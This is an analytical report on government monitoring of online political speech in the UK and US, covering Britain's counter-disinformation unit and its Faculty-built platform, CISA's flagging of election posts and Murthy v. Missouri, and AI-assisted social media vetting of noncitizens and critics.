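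The fact sheet also falsely stated that the Rapid Response Unit "never had any contact with social media companies". On April 10, 2020, a member of the unit emailed Facebook asking it to urgently remove a post by a courier delivering Covid-19 tests. The post was supposed to be visible only to the courier's Facebook friends.

### Recorded, flagged or removed

The government did not necessarily ask a platform to act on an entry in a report, or get anything removed when it did ask. The available numbers are very incomplete at every stage.

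| Stage | What is known | What is not known |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded in a report | Hundreds of pages released to people who asked for their data | How many posts and people the reports covered |
| Flagged to a platform | A reported 95% fall after January 2023 | How many posts the unit flagged in any year |
| Found to break the rules | 42% of the unit's flags to Twitter; over 90% of Covid-19 referrals, according to the government | Which posts they were |
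| Removed | Individual cases, such as the Russian Embassy tweet | The total |

Fewer than 42% of the flags to Twitter may have led to removals, because a platform can also label a post or reduce its reach. A flagged post can disappear for reasons other than the flag. The Rapid Response Unit flagged six posts in April 2020 that later came down, but in the only case with published emails, Facebook said the courier had disabled his own account.

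Big Brother Watch reported the 95% fall in June 2024 and credited its own investigation, which it had published in January 2023. Exposure may well have made officials more cautious. But the pandemic work had also wound down by then, and the first year of the war in Ukraine, when the unit was reporting Russian claims, was over. Without yearly totals, it is impossible to separate these causes or tell whether the fall was from thousands of posts or from dozens. (The government's fact sheet contains an unrelated 95%: the share of referrals since the invasion of Ukraine that concerned state-backed disinformation.)

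### The same unit under Labour

The first known controversy under Labour came within weeks of the election. In late July 2024 a teenager murdered three girls in Southport. False claims that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker spread online, and riots followed. On August 3 and 4, as rioters attacked hotels housing asylum seekers, the renamed unit emailed TikTok about posts on asylum and policing.

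One post showed a rejected freedom-of-information request about the location of asylum hotels and referred to "undocumented fighting-age males". Officials also raised "concerning narratives" about a "two-tier" system, in which police allegedly treated white protesters more harshly than others. Cook reports in *Secretive Whitehall 'spy' unit used by Government to target social media posts* that the emails asked TikTok how it was dealing with such content but did not ask it to remove anything.

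The officials faced a real emergency, and a post about where asylum seekers lived could have helped rioters choose a target. Flagging the complaint about two-tier policing is harder to justify on those grounds, because it was an accusation against the police and, by extension, the government. Nigel Farage, a leading opponent of Labour, repeated it within days. An email about a "narrative" during a riot may also put some pressure on a platform to act, even if nobody asks it to.

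The public learned of the emails only because a committee of the US House of Representatives had issued a subpoena to TikTok.

### The platform built by Faculty

Meanwhile, the government had been paying for software that could do much more of this work automatically. In October 2021, DCMS's *Counter-Disinformation Data Project Business Case* (2021) sought approval to spend £8.4 million on sharing and analysing data across departments. The next year, the AI company Faculty received a £1.3 million contract for related technical support, according to Contracts Finder (2022), the government's procurement website.

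According to Contracts Finder (2024), a further £2.3 million contract paid Faculty to develop and run the Counter-Disinformation Data Platform from February 20, 2024. The Conservatives awarded it, but the notice did not appear until November, after Labour had taken office. Some coverage therefore presented the platform as a Labour project, including *Labour will use AI to snoop on “concerning” social media* (Attenborough, 2025), which reproduces part of a Telegraph report.

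The platform is meant to search for foreign interference, detect deepfakes and analyse narratives, so that analysts can "find the most concerning posts" and tell policymakers what may need action. The department said it looks only for threats to national security and public safety, and that early testing focused on foreign states' influence during elections. But according to an internal summary, the tool could be "pivoted to focus on any priority area". Officials could therefore switch it from monitoring Russian accounts to monitoring critics of asylum policy by changing what it looks for.

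There is no public evidence that they have done so. But the 2021 business case shows how easily the problem can be defined to include criticism. It cited a 350% rise in interactions with posts "criticising COVID-19 vaccines" on six Facebook pages as evidence that engagement with misinformation was growing. Some criticism of vaccines is false and dangerous, but some comes from people like de Figueiredo. A classifier that treated the two alike would repeat Logically's mistakes on a larger scale.

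Outsiders cannot check what the platform does with such posts. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom-of-information request listed 13 documents about the project. The department withheld two of them in full: a report on the project's first phase and the description of how the platform would operate. It argued that hostile states could use the details to refine their campaigns. That is a reasonable argument for keeping detection methods secret, but it does not explain why the public cannot see error rates or a list of permitted topics.

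Faculty was still developing the software in January 2026, according to a minister's written answer (Narayan, 2026, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*). Another company, The Global Strategy Network, was analysing online narratives under a £1.2 million contract that ran until March (Contracts Finder, 2025).

### Records of criticism outside the unit

Other public bodies also collect political posts. Prevent is a government programme to stop people being drawn into terrorism, and critics say it stigmatises Muslims. In September 2026 a rights group published documents about the Prevent Standards and Compliance Unit, which is linked to the Home Office. The unit had recorded 77 "observations" of criticism between March 2024 and February 2025, a period that covers both Conservative and Labour governments. Most came from X, but they also included articles in the Guardian and the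 Telegraph, and posts from or about organisations such as the Open Rights Group.

The unit files these as "open-source complaints" and tries to verify them. The people who wrote the posts had not submitted complaints, though a body that handles complaints could have a good reason to look for problems that nobody has reported to it directly. It is unclear what else the unit does with the records. *Government monitoring X for people who publicly criticise Prevent* (Smith, 2026) says the group does not know whether the unit used automated tools. The unit logged 77 entries in a year, few enough that one person could have found them by searching manually.

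After the Southport riots, ministers set up a separate police team to monitor protest-related activity online. The team has referred 106 posts to local forces, according to the Free Speech Union's *Elite police squad reports over 100 social media posts to local forces*. American Greatness' *British Police Unit Flags Over 100 Social Media Posts for Arrest* (2026) reports that fifty of those referrals came in June 2026, after footage connected with the murder of a teenager, Henry Nowak, led to protests and riots in Southampton.

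Both outlets oppose the team's work, but the figures come from freedom-of-information requests. The figures cover referrals, not arrests. Police chiefs would not describe the posts, so it is impossible to tell how many incited violence and how many merely expressed anger at the police. There is no evidence on whether AI found the posts.

### Who could check the unit

The government's fact sheet says that the Counter Disinformation Unit is accountable to ministers, who answer to Parliament, and that Parliament had discussed it more than 200 times. But MPs asked 12 times about its resources and 19 times how much content it had flagged, and ministers refused to answer any of these questions. In December 2022 the Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees Britain's intelligence agencies, complained of an "erosion of oversight" because the government would not let it examine the unit.

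Storey confirms that no specific regulator oversaw the unit. The Information Commissioner could enforce data protection law, but that law mainly governs how officials handle personal data, not whether their choice of topics favours the incumbent. An official who logged too many critics therefore had little reason to expect anyone outside the government to notice. In April 2024 Parliament's culture committee called for an independent review.

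Freedom-of-information requests filled only a small part of this gap. Big Brother Watch made at least 20 requests about the unit, and the government refused 19 of them in full, at least 14 with a minister's approval. The group obtained the unit's staffing and budget figures only after the Information Commissioner intervened. The Prevent records also came out only after an appeal to the Commissioner.

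Subject access requests, which let people ask for the data an organisation holds about them, were far more productive. They uncovered most of the named examples, and one led to a formal apology. The Rapid Response Unit had called the broadcaster Julia Hartley-Brewer a "known vaccine sceptic" in a report sent to 64 British officials and to US counter-terrorism officials. She was vaccinated and regularly spoke about the benefits of vaccines on her show. The government admitted the description was "inaccurate and not impartial".

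Such requests work only if people suspect they are in the files and officials find the right pages. When Carlo asked for her data, Logically gave her a report it had sent to the department, but the department did not disclose it. Under the unit's policy, staff must now also remove names from reports wherever possible and review after two years whether they still need any personal data. This protects people's privacy but makes it harder for them to discover that officials recorded their posts. According to Big Brother Watch's legal advice, a court challenge without a known victim would have little or no chance of success.

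## United States, 2018 to 2024: flagging election falsehoods to platforms

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, had no more formal power over platforms than the British unit did. It forwarded posts about elections to the companies, which decided what to do with them. But critics say CISA became part of a censorship operation under President Joe Biden, and his successor, Donald Trump, has made a broader version of that accusation official policy. The Supreme Court heard the dispute in 2024 but did not decide whether anyone had broken the law.

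Trump was president until January 2021, Biden until January 2025, and Trump again after that. The Democrats were therefore in opposition during the 2020 election, when most of the documented flagging took place, and the Republicans were in opposition for the next four years.

### How CISA passed reports to platforms

Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in November 2018 to protect government networks and critical infrastructure, such as power grids and election systems. The agency took over a Countering Foreign Influence Task Force that the Department of Homeland Security had set up that March. About 10,000 state and local jurisdictions run American elections, and few have staff to watch social media. An election official who saw a false post about voting could send it to CISA, which forwarded it to the platform. The agency's staff called this "switchboarding."

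*The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, a highly critical report from the Senate Commerce Committee under its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, reproduces one such exchange. A Maryland official emailed CISA several tweets about mail-in ballots. Brian Scully, who led the task force, forwarded them to Twitter. Twitter replied that it would escalate them and later confirmed that it had acted on them for breaking its rules.

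Scully testified in a lawsuit that the companies made these decisions under their own policies. But he acknowledged that they would not have moderated the posts if nobody had flagged them. His team did not check whether a post came from abroad before forwarding it, although the task force's name suggested a foreign focus.

### The Election Integrity Partnership

Four Stanford students who had interned at CISA noticed that no federal agency had the job of correcting domestic falsehoods about voting. They took the problem to the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group. After consulting CISA, the observatory formed the Election Integrity Partnership in July 2020 with the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, the analytics company Graphika and the Atlantic Council's DFRLab. *The Long Fuse* (2021), the partnership's report, describes how it worked.

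The group covered false or misleading claims about voting procedures, attempts to deter people from voting, encouragement of fraud, and unsupported claims that the results were illegitimate. It excluded claims about a candidate's character or actions. Each incident became a "ticket" in Jira, a program companies use to track customer requests. One ticket could cover a single post or hundreds of links.

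A ticket from October 13, 2020, shows the process. A civil society group reported a Facebook post whose advice about marks on ballots was well-meant but did not apply in every state. A first-tier analyst archived the post and found that other people had copied its text word for word, including on other platforms. A more senior analyst then added Facebook and Twitter to the ticket so the platforms could check the post against their own rules. A manager also shared it with the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a largely government-funded non-profit that passed information to and from election officials. First-tier analysts tracked the ticket until the platforms responded.

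People did nearly all of this work. The partnership's 120 analysts worked in four-hour shifts, covering up to 20 hours a day around the election. They used the platforms' search functions, reverse image searches, and tools for following lists of public accounts, such as CrowdTangle and Junkipedia. The published workflow includes no AI classifier for choosing posts. CISA hired two companies to build pilot portals for tracking online narratives, but according to the Senate committee, these never got beyond a test version.

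About 79% of the tickets came from the partnership's own staff and 16% from CIS, which mostly relayed reports from election officials. Other tips came from the State Department's Global Engagement Center (GEC), which countered foreign propaganda, and from groups including the Democratic National Committee and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. No Republican Party body appears on the partnership's list of reporting groups, which gave critics a fair reason to question the partnership's neutrality.

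### What happened to the links

The partnership processed 639 tickets within its remit. Of these, 72% concerned claims that undermined confidence in the result, and fewer than 1% involved foreign interference. Analysts added an outside organisation to 363 tickets, sometimes only to keep it informed. They added Twitter to 220 and Facebook to 158.

On December 7, 2020, about a month after the election, the researchers ran a program that visited 4,832 links from the tickets to see what the platforms had done.

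| Result | Share of links | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Warning label | 21% | 1,010 |
| Removed | 13% | 630 |
| Hidden behind a warning | 1% | 50 |
| No visible action | 65% | 3,140 |

The 35% that showed some action may be too high as a measure of how often the partnership persuaded a platform, because users may have deleted some of the posts themselves and a platform may have found others without help. It may also be too low, because the program could not detect whether a platform had shown a post to fewer people. Still, the figures show that platforms often left reported posts alone, which would be surprising if they had been taking orders.

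The Senate committee says the partnership sent platforms over 600 tickets, which the committee describes as requests to remove content. That figure appears to include all tickets, shared or not. The partnership says it shared only 363 with outside organisations, which included election officials as well as platforms.

### The case that this was censorship

A stronger point for the critics than the ticket count is that CISA helped start a private project that did what the government had no clear authority to do. *The Long Fuse* itself says that no federal agency had authority over election misinformation from domestic sources, and presents this as a gap for outside groups to fill. Critics see the gap as deliberate, because the First Amendment protects even most false political speech from the government. The committee repeatedly asked Homeland Security which law allowed CISA to work on such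 speech, and the department did not cite one.

Many tickets also required judgment. Analysts found an outside fact-check for only about 42% of them. The rest included posts that few people had seen and claims that were hard to prove or disprove. Coders marked 49% of the tickets as exaggerating an issue, and 26% as wrongly presenting a problem with the voting process as partisan. A voter who posts a real photograph of discarded ballots and blames the other party may be wrong about the cause, but disputes over what an event means are also part of ordinary politics.

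The partnership's work may have influenced the platforms' rules as well as their handling of individual posts. In August 2020 the partnership published a comparison of the platforms' election policies, and it updated the comparison as several platforms tightened their rules. The committee describes this influence as pressure, but the partnership listed it among its successes.

Under Biden, CISA replaced the foreign influence task force with a team for misinformation, disinformation and "malinformation", which the agency defined as factual information used out of context to mislead or harm. The new team had 15 full- and part-time staff and could respond to current events such as the pandemic. Jen Easterly, Biden's CISA director, described the public's "cognitive infrastructure" as the most critical infrastructure, and such a remit could cover almost any political opinion. According to the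 committee, even the national associations of state election officials, whom CISA was trying to help, recommended that it stop this work because so much of the material was domestic.

CISA stopped forwarding posts in early 2022. Scully said it stopped because of the workload, so the decision was not an admission that the practice was wrong. CIS and the partnership kept reporting posts during that year's elections.

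### The case that it was not

The best argument in the system's defence is that, whatever its other faults, it did not serve the incumbent in the 2020 election. The task force, CISA, the forwarding of posts and the partnership all began while Trump was president, although the Senate report's subtitle blames the Biden administration. In 2020 Trump's own Department of Homeland Security was passing on complaints about false claims of election fraud, and the partnership named him and his family among the main repeat spreaders of such claims.

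Officials of both parties seem to have used it. Tickets from CIS were more likely than the other tickets to concern Washington, Ohio and Connecticut. In 2020, the chief election officials of Washington and Ohio were Republicans, and Connecticut's was a Democrat. Kim Wyman, who held the post in Washington, later became a senior election adviser at CISA.

Some of the reports also concerned plain fraud. CIS raised half of the partnership's tickets about fake official election accounts and four of its nine tickets about phishing, in which criminals impersonate somebody to obtain personal data. In one email, scammers posed as a federal election agency and sent Arizona voters to a copy of a state website that asked for their Social Security numbers. Scammers also used a fake Kentucky election site to tell voters that votes had been lost and ask for their personal details. Few people would object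 to an official reporting such fraud, and the officials being impersonated are well placed to notice it.

The partisan charge is more plausible after January 2021, when CISA answered to a Democratic president, Joe Biden, and most people still disputing the 2020 result were his opponents. But the agency forwarded posts for only about another year, and it has not given the Senate committee its log of them. Although the known cases do not show that CISA chose posts to help Biden, they do show that an agency under his control had an open channel for reporting his critics and a remit broad enough to cover their posts.

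### What the Supreme Court decided

Missouri, Louisiana and five individuals sued dozens of federal officials in 2022, arguing that the White House, health agencies, the FBI and CISA had pressured platforms into suppressing posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so the plaintiffs had to show that officials were responsible for the platforms' decisions. A district judge in Louisiana found that officials probably were responsible and issued an injunction. An appeals court narrowed the injunction but agreed that officials had coerced or "significantly encouraged" the companies.

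On June 26, 2024, the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three in *Murthy v. Missouri*. It decided the case on standing, the rule that a plaintiff must have an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could remedy. Because the plaintiffs wanted to stop future conduct, past censorship was not enough to give them standing. They had to show a substantial risk that at least one platform would soon restrict the speech of at least one of them because of the actions of at least one agency they had sued.

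The plaintiffs failed mainly on causation. The lower courts had not established that a particular official's request led to a particular removal, and platforms had begun restricting some of the plaintiffs' posts before most of the contacts with officials. Jim Hoft, who runs The Gateway Pundit, had the most direct complaint about election posts. The partnership ranked his site among the leading sources of misinformation in its data. But Twitter had restricted his content under its own rule against posting intimate images without consent, and he could not link the restrictions to the FBI or CISA. The majority also called many of the district court's factual findings "clearly erroneous", according to Route Fifty's *Supreme Court rules that government can ask social media platforms to remove misinformation* (2024).

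That headline overstates the judgment. The court did not rule on whether officials had violated the First Amendment, or on when a request becomes a threat. Its test is also very hard for any user to meet, because the government and the platforms hold the emails that could prove the cause. The Maryland exchange suggests that such proof can exist for a single post, but the people who posted those tweets were not among the plaintiffs.

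Dissenting in *Murthy v. Missouri*, Alito (2024) wrote that if the lower courts had read the record correctly, this was among the most important free speech cases in years. He accused senior officials of "unrelenting pressure" on Facebook, in a passage quoted in the National Constitution Center's *the supreme court rules on government pressure websites to moderate content*. That passage concerns the White House and posts about Covid-19. The conduct it describes is the plaintiffs' strongest evidence of coercion, but it does not show that the emails CISA forwarded were coercive.

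### A settlement between allies

The case went back to Louisiana, where the judge allowed the plaintiffs to seek more evidence on standing. On his first day back in office, Trump signed an executive order declaring that the previous administration had "trampled free speech rights". Two weeks later the court paused the search for evidence. By March 2026 two of the original plaintiffs had left the case to take jobs in the health agencies they had been suing.

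The two sides settled in March 2026. The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, dated March 23, binds CISA, the Surgeon General and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for ten years. They may not threaten five named platforms with punishment to get protected speech taken down, or dictate the platforms' moderation decisions. They may still give platforms information and say publicly that a post is wrong. The ban covers only the plaintiffs' own posts, and if an agency violates it, the court can do little more than order the agency to retract a statement.

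The decree summarises the plaintiffs' allegations, quotes Trump's order, and states that the settlement is not an admission about the facts, apart from anything its text says explicitly. It does not acknowledge that the Biden administration censored posts, although the Missouri Attorney General's Office announced that it did. DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, points out that two of the three subjects Missouri listed, the 2020 election and a news report about Hunter Biden's laptop, predate Biden's presidency. Renée DiResta helped lead the partnership's Stanford team, so she has a stake in the argument, but the text of the decree supports her on this point.

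She also argues that the government wanted to lose. A defendant normally resists a plaintiff's account of events, but here both sides blamed the previous president, who was no longer a party in any practical sense. An incumbent can use such a settlement to make an accusation against its rivals look like a court finding. Because only the parties can enforce the decree, it does not protect a Democrat whose posts a Trump official wants removed.

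### Closing the units and excluding researchers

Officials had begun to scale back their efforts against election falsehoods before the 2024 election. Michigan Public (2024) reported in June that CISA had stopped using its website to debunk election rumours in real time. It and the FBI had resumed some contact with platforms, but officials were wary of calling out false claims, including AI-generated deepfakes, unless the claims clearly came from abroad and threatened grave harm. The researchers who had studied election rumours faced large legal bills.

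Congress cut off funding for the GEC in late 2024, and the State Department shut its successor office in April 2025. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and CISA put staff who had worked on election misinformation on leave. In April 2026 the State Department settled a lawsuit by Texas and two conservative outlets, The Daily Wire and The Federalist. The plaintiffs had argued that the GEC was responsible for the outlets' low ratings from private firms it had supported, but no court had ruled on that claim. The settlement bars the department until 2036 from funding or promoting tools meant to suppress or "fact-check" Americans' protected speech, although it may still work on foreign threats.

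The government then targeted people outside government. In 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the US would refuse visas to foreigners who were "complicit in censoring Americans". He said that foreign officials had taken action against American companies and residents without any authority. That is a reasonable complaint for one government to make about another. But according to Masnick (2026), a fierce critic of the policy, in *Rubio Wanted To Ban ‘Censors’ From Entering The US*, it also covered people who had worked in disinformation research, fact-checking or content moderation.

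The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members include noncitizens working in the US, sued. On July 14, 2026, Judge James Boasberg in Washington blocked the policy. He found that it probably violated the First Amendment by treating support for stricter content moderation as grounds for exclusion or deportation (Raymond, 2026, *US judge blocks Trump administration's visa limits for social media researchers*, Reuters). He wrote that researchers could reasonably fear for their immigration status "simply because they work in content moderation", whether or not they had any link to a foreign government's censorship. The block is temporary, and the judge found only that the coalition was likely to win (*DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy*, Law360).

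### Whether the opposition is safer

The best evidence that ending the work protected political speech comes from Scully. If platforms would not have acted on the posts without CISA's emails, a government agency caused some lawful American speech to be removed. Closing that channel now protects Democrats in particular, because an agency under Trump can no longer use it to report their claims about an election. The harm from missed foreign operations may also be small. Fewer than 1% of the partnership's tickets involved foreign interference, and the Senate committee cites a 2023 New York University study that found no meaningful effect of Russia's Twitter campaign on the 2016 election.

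That 1% is weak evidence about covert campaigns, though, because the analysts worked mainly from public posts, which rarely reveal who runs an account. The FBI task force and the GEC were set up to deal with foreign operations, but the government closed them along with the work on domestic speech, and nobody can count the campaigns that went unnoticed as a result. Platforms can still look for covert networks, but they can stop at any time. An election office that finds a copy of its website collecting Social Security numbers has lost a federal partner that knew whom to call.

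The closures have helped critics of the government less than it might appear, because the same administration has tried to deport people for their views on content moderation and now uses AI to review noncitizens' posts. The US could have stopped reporting disputed opinions while keeping its work on foreign networks and impersonation. The Senate committee itself recommended making federal agencies' contacts with platforms more transparent and giving companies a way to report pressure from officials. Under such rules, CISA could have forwarded the fake Arizona website openly, and a voter whose tweet it forwarded would have been more likely to find out.

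## United States, 2025 to 2026: AI review of critics' posts

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed an order against federal censorship that protects only the speech of American citizens. In a second order that day, he told officials to make sure that foreigners in the country "do not bear hostile attitudes" toward its citizens, culture or government. Within seven weeks, federal agents had arrested a permanent resident over his part in campus protests against Israel's war in Gaza, and the State Department was reportedly using AI to review foreign students' social media accounts.

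The incumbent is President Trump. His officials first targeted noncitizens who had protested in support of the Palestinians. They have since tried to identify the people behind accounts that criticise immigration enforcement, and those people may well be citizens.

The best evidence comes from *AAUP v. Rubio*, a lawsuit by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association. Judge William Young heard 15 witnesses in a nine-day trial in July 2025. Officials' public statements show what they wanted people to believe, but they are weaker evidence of what their software can do. The claims about AI come mainly from a press report and a lawsuit by three unions that has not reached trial.

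### From a list of names to an arrest

On February 28, 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable titled "Catch and Revoke" to more than 200 diplomatic posts. According to *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* (Young, 2025), the cable instructed consular officers to use law enforcement systems to monitor visa holders, including those already in the United States, and generally to revoke the visa of anyone caught misusing it. The cable relied on powers the State Department already had.

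In early March, leaders at Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), told its Office of Intelligence to look into the protesters. Peter Hatch, who had run the office since 2019, had never received such a request. His superiors told him to check the names on Canary Mission, a private website that lists more than 5,000 people and whose stated purpose is to document those who promote hatred of the US, Israel and Jews. Hatch had not heard of the site before. More names came from another activist group's website and from HSI's leaders.

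Hatch's office formed a "Tiger Team" of analysts, some from counterterrorism and counterintelligence work. They searched public and non-public sources and wrote "reports of analysis" on fewer than 250 of the 5,000 people. Their instructions covered violence, obstruction and support for terrorist organizations, but nobody defined "support". Hatch testified that analysts looked for anything from donations to statements in favor of a terrorist leader.

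HSI then sent selected reports to the State Department with a letter asking it to consider action. John Armstrong, a senior official, could revoke a person's visa at his discretion. For green card holders, Rubio had to decide personally that their presence compromised a compelling foreign policy interest. In a related case, the government could name only four earlier uses of that power, all in the 1990s and none over speech inside the country. After either decision, ICE could issue an arrest warrant without going to a judge.

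Rümeysa Öztürk, a Tufts University graduate student on a student visa, went through the whole process in eight days. HSI's March 17 report included her Canary Mission entry and an opinion article she co-wrote with other students urging Tufts to sell its investments in companies tied to Israel. HSI's March 21 letter linked her to a student group that Tufts had suspended, although there was no evidence that she belonged to it.

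That same day a State Department official, Stuart Wilson, reviewed the file. He wrote that HSI had provided no evidence that Öztürk had done anything antisemitic or expressed support for a terrorist organisation, and that its information did not make her ineligible for a visa. But he pointed out that Armstrong could revoke the visa anyway, and recommended doing so. Armstrong agreed within hours, and plainclothes agents arrested Öztürk on March 25.

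Human review, a common proposal for catching the mistakes of automated systems, made no difference in this case. A reviewer noticed that the evidence was missing, but the law allowed officials to act without it.

Some of the other files contained more. Yunseo Chung, a permanent resident, faced charges including trespass after a protest at Barnard College. HSI passed on accusations that Mohsen Mahdawi had told protesters to push pro-Israel students. Badar Khan Suri's father-in-law was a senior Hamas figure. The file on Mahmoud Khalil, who had negotiated for protesters at Columbia University, recorded no criminal history. Agents arrested him on March 8, two days after HSI's report. Armstrong told Rubio that HSI had found no other grounds for deporting Chung, Khalil or Mahdawi, such as material support for terrorism. He also warned that courts would probably scrutinise the decisions.

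### Where AI comes in

By Young's account, the names for these five reports came from websites and superiors, and people did the searching. The main source for the claim that AI was used is an Axios report of March 6, 2025, which cited senior State Department officials. The three unions rely on that report in their *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (United Auto Workers, 2026) when they claim that Catch and Revoke includes "AI-assisted reviews" of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts. Axios also reported that officials had begun examining 100,000 people in the government's database of foreign students and exchange visitors.

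Some kind of AI review probably took place, since officials had little reason to invent it. But no public evidence shows which model they used, what instructions they gave it, how often it was wrong, or whether anything it flagged led to an arrest. Rubio would not explain how his department identified people, saying "we're looking for more people".

AI would matter most by increasing the number of people the government can check. Hatch told the court that a small group of analysts would have needed six months to get through 5,000 names. At that speed, the same group would need 150 years to check the estimated 1.5 million foreign students. Software can do a first pass over all of them and leave analysts with a list short enough to read.

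The government has also greatly increased the number of accounts it checks by making reviews mandatory for more visa applicants. A March 25, 2025 cable ordered social media checks for several groups of applicants, including anyone who had been in the US on a student or exchange visa between October 7, 2023 and August 31, 2024. That period begins with the Hamas attack on Israel and includes the largest campus protests. The State Department extended the checks to all applicants for student and exchange visas in June 2025, and to applicants for H-1B skilled-worker visas in December.

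In March 2026, according to the complaint, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides on green cards, told its officers to treat "anti-American" or antisemitic activity as an overwhelmingly negative factor. The complaint draws on a New York Times report about the training materials, whose examples included a map with Israel's name replaced by "Palestine" and a post reading "Stop Israeli Terror in Palestine". Such examples could also be used to instruct a language model, though there is no public evidence that USCIS has done so.

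### What judges have decided so far

On September 30, 2025, Young found "by clear and convincing evidence" that Rubio, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem and their subordinates had set out to chill the speech of noncitizens in the two associations. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard of proof than civil cases normally require. Young also held that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same free speech rights as citizens.

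Young was more cautious about the remedy and declined to issue a broad injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Noem, Rubio Slammed for ‘Breathtaking’ Free Speech Plot*. In January 2026 he declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. For members of the two associations, he added a presumption that any change to their immigration status was retaliation, which the government could rebut with evidence. An appeals court has suspended that protection, according to *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, a case page from the Knight Institute, which represents the associations. By late November 2026 the appeals court had received all the written arguments but had not scheduled a hearing.

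In August, a court in California went further in *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026), a case that a student newspaper helped bring. It agreed with the plaintiffs that the legal provisions behind the visa revocations and deportations were themselves unconstitutional.

Protesters can still be detained despite these rulings. A federal judge in New Jersey ordered Khalil's release, but an appeals court reversed that decision two to one in January 2026. The appeals court held that his case must first go through the immigration courts, which are part of the Justice Department, and did not decide whether the government had violated his right to free speech, First Amendment Watch reports.

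The unions' case, *UAW v. State Department*, is at a much earlier stage. On October 1, 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein rejected the government's request to dismiss it, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group that represents the unions. The ruling gives the unions a chance to demand documents about the AI program. It does not confirm that the program works as they say, because a judge considering a request to dismiss assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law.

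### The government's case

Officials defend the program partly by pointing out that the posts are public. Rubio argues that a visa is a privilege. He says he would have refused one to an applicant who announced plans to support Hamas and shut down universities, so he should be able to revoke the visa of a student who does those things. Armstrong stressed the danger of missing an attacker: "If we get this stuff wrong, you get 9/11."

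The trial was about what officials did after reading public posts. The government selected people largely for their views on Israel and then detained several of them, which is viewpoint-based surveillance followed by punishment. Reading a public post takes no special power, and an officer who finds a threat of violence in one should act on it.

The argument about visas is stronger, because Congress gave officials wide discretion to revoke them, with no exception for lawful speech. It works less well for Chung, Khalil and Mahdawi, who were permanent residents. The provision Rubio used against them generally protects lawful statements and associations, unless the secretary personally finds that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake. In a radio interview after Khalil's arrest, the deputy homeland security secretary, Troy Edgar, repeatedly referred to Khalil's student visa, although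 the interviewer kept reminding him that Khalil had a green card. Edgar did not say no when asked whether any criticism of the US government was a deportable offense.

The government needs to prevent attacks, and some Jewish students did face harassment and threats. It could look for threats, assault and trespass without asking what people think of Israel. Instead, it moved analysts from counterterrorism to reviewing a list of activists that a private website had compiled.

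The State Department's published definition of antisemitism excludes criticism of Israel similar to criticism of any other country. Armstrong, who recommended or approved the action in all five cases, testified that he had received no guidance on what antisemitism meant. He considers it "a dodge" when people say they oppose only Israel, not Jews. An official who holds that view will tend to read most harsh criticism of Israel as antisemitism.

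### What people stopped saying

Several professors told the court how the arrests had changed their behavior. Nadje Al-Ali, a permanent resident who teaches at Brown University, cancelled trips abroad, stopped going to protests and gave up work on an article about Hamas and Israel. She said she would resume research, travel and public speaking on the subject if the policy ended. Megan Hyska, a Canadian philosopher at Northwestern University, said Khalil's arrest shocked her because a green card had not protected him.

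The unions describe similar effects among many more people. They are the United Auto Workers, which represents about 120,000 workers in higher education, the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers. According to the complaint, noncitizen members have deleted accounts and old posts, left leadership roles and avoided union elections, and some prospective members have decided not to join. The unions also say citizens have stopped posting to protect noncitizen relatives and colleagues.

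The professors' testimony is stronger evidence because they gave it under oath and the government's lawyers could question them. But they belong to organisations that sued, so they are not a random sample of foreign academics. The unions' claims cover many more people, but no court has tested them. Neither case can show how much was lost overall, because nobody can count the articles that people decided not to write.

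The government responded in March 2026 that the unions lacked standing, according to Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. That argument defeated the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri*, who could not show that officials had caused platforms to remove their posts. Causation is easier to establish in this case because the government itself is punishing people. In January 2026 the judge in the Stanford case held that a chilling effect on speech is enough of an injury to sue over, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio*.

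Officials seem to have wanted people to feel watched. In May 2024 Trump told donors that he would deport any student who protested. According to the complaint, he added that once foreign students heard this, "they're going to behave". USCIS wrote on X in April 2025 that "EVERYONE should be on notice" and that its social media vetting "never stops". The day after the unions sued, the State Department called the social network Bluesky "a great place to research visa revocations".

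A student who believes that AI reads every post has the same reason to keep quiet whether the system works well, works badly or has been switched off.

### Zignal Labs and the other tools that ICE buys

Zignal Labs' software is dual-use. The company's earlier products tracked what people were saying about clients' brands and how stories were spreading. In 2025 ICE signed a $5.7 million contract for a Zignal system that reportedly processes more than 8 billion posts a day.

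| What the software does | What a company might do with it | What an immigration agency might do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Collects posts on a topic | Find complaints about a product | Find posts about immigration raids |
| Groups them into narratives | Trace a damaging rumour | Trace a campaign against the raids |
| Ranks accounts by influence | Choose whom to reply to or sponsor | Choose whom to investigate |
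| Sends an alert when activity rises | Prepare a press statement | Send agents |

The first column is the same for both users, but the consequences for the person who wrote the post are very different, because a company cannot detain anyone. The right-hand column lists possible uses, and there is no public evidence that ICE has used Zignal's system against critics in these ways.

Somebody looking for disinformation would want the same four functions, but the ICE contract alone does not show that Zignal sold this system for detecting disinformation. The case is therefore not a proven example of the government turning a disinformation detector on its critics. It supports the narrower claim that an enforcement agency can use general software for following public debate without converting it first.

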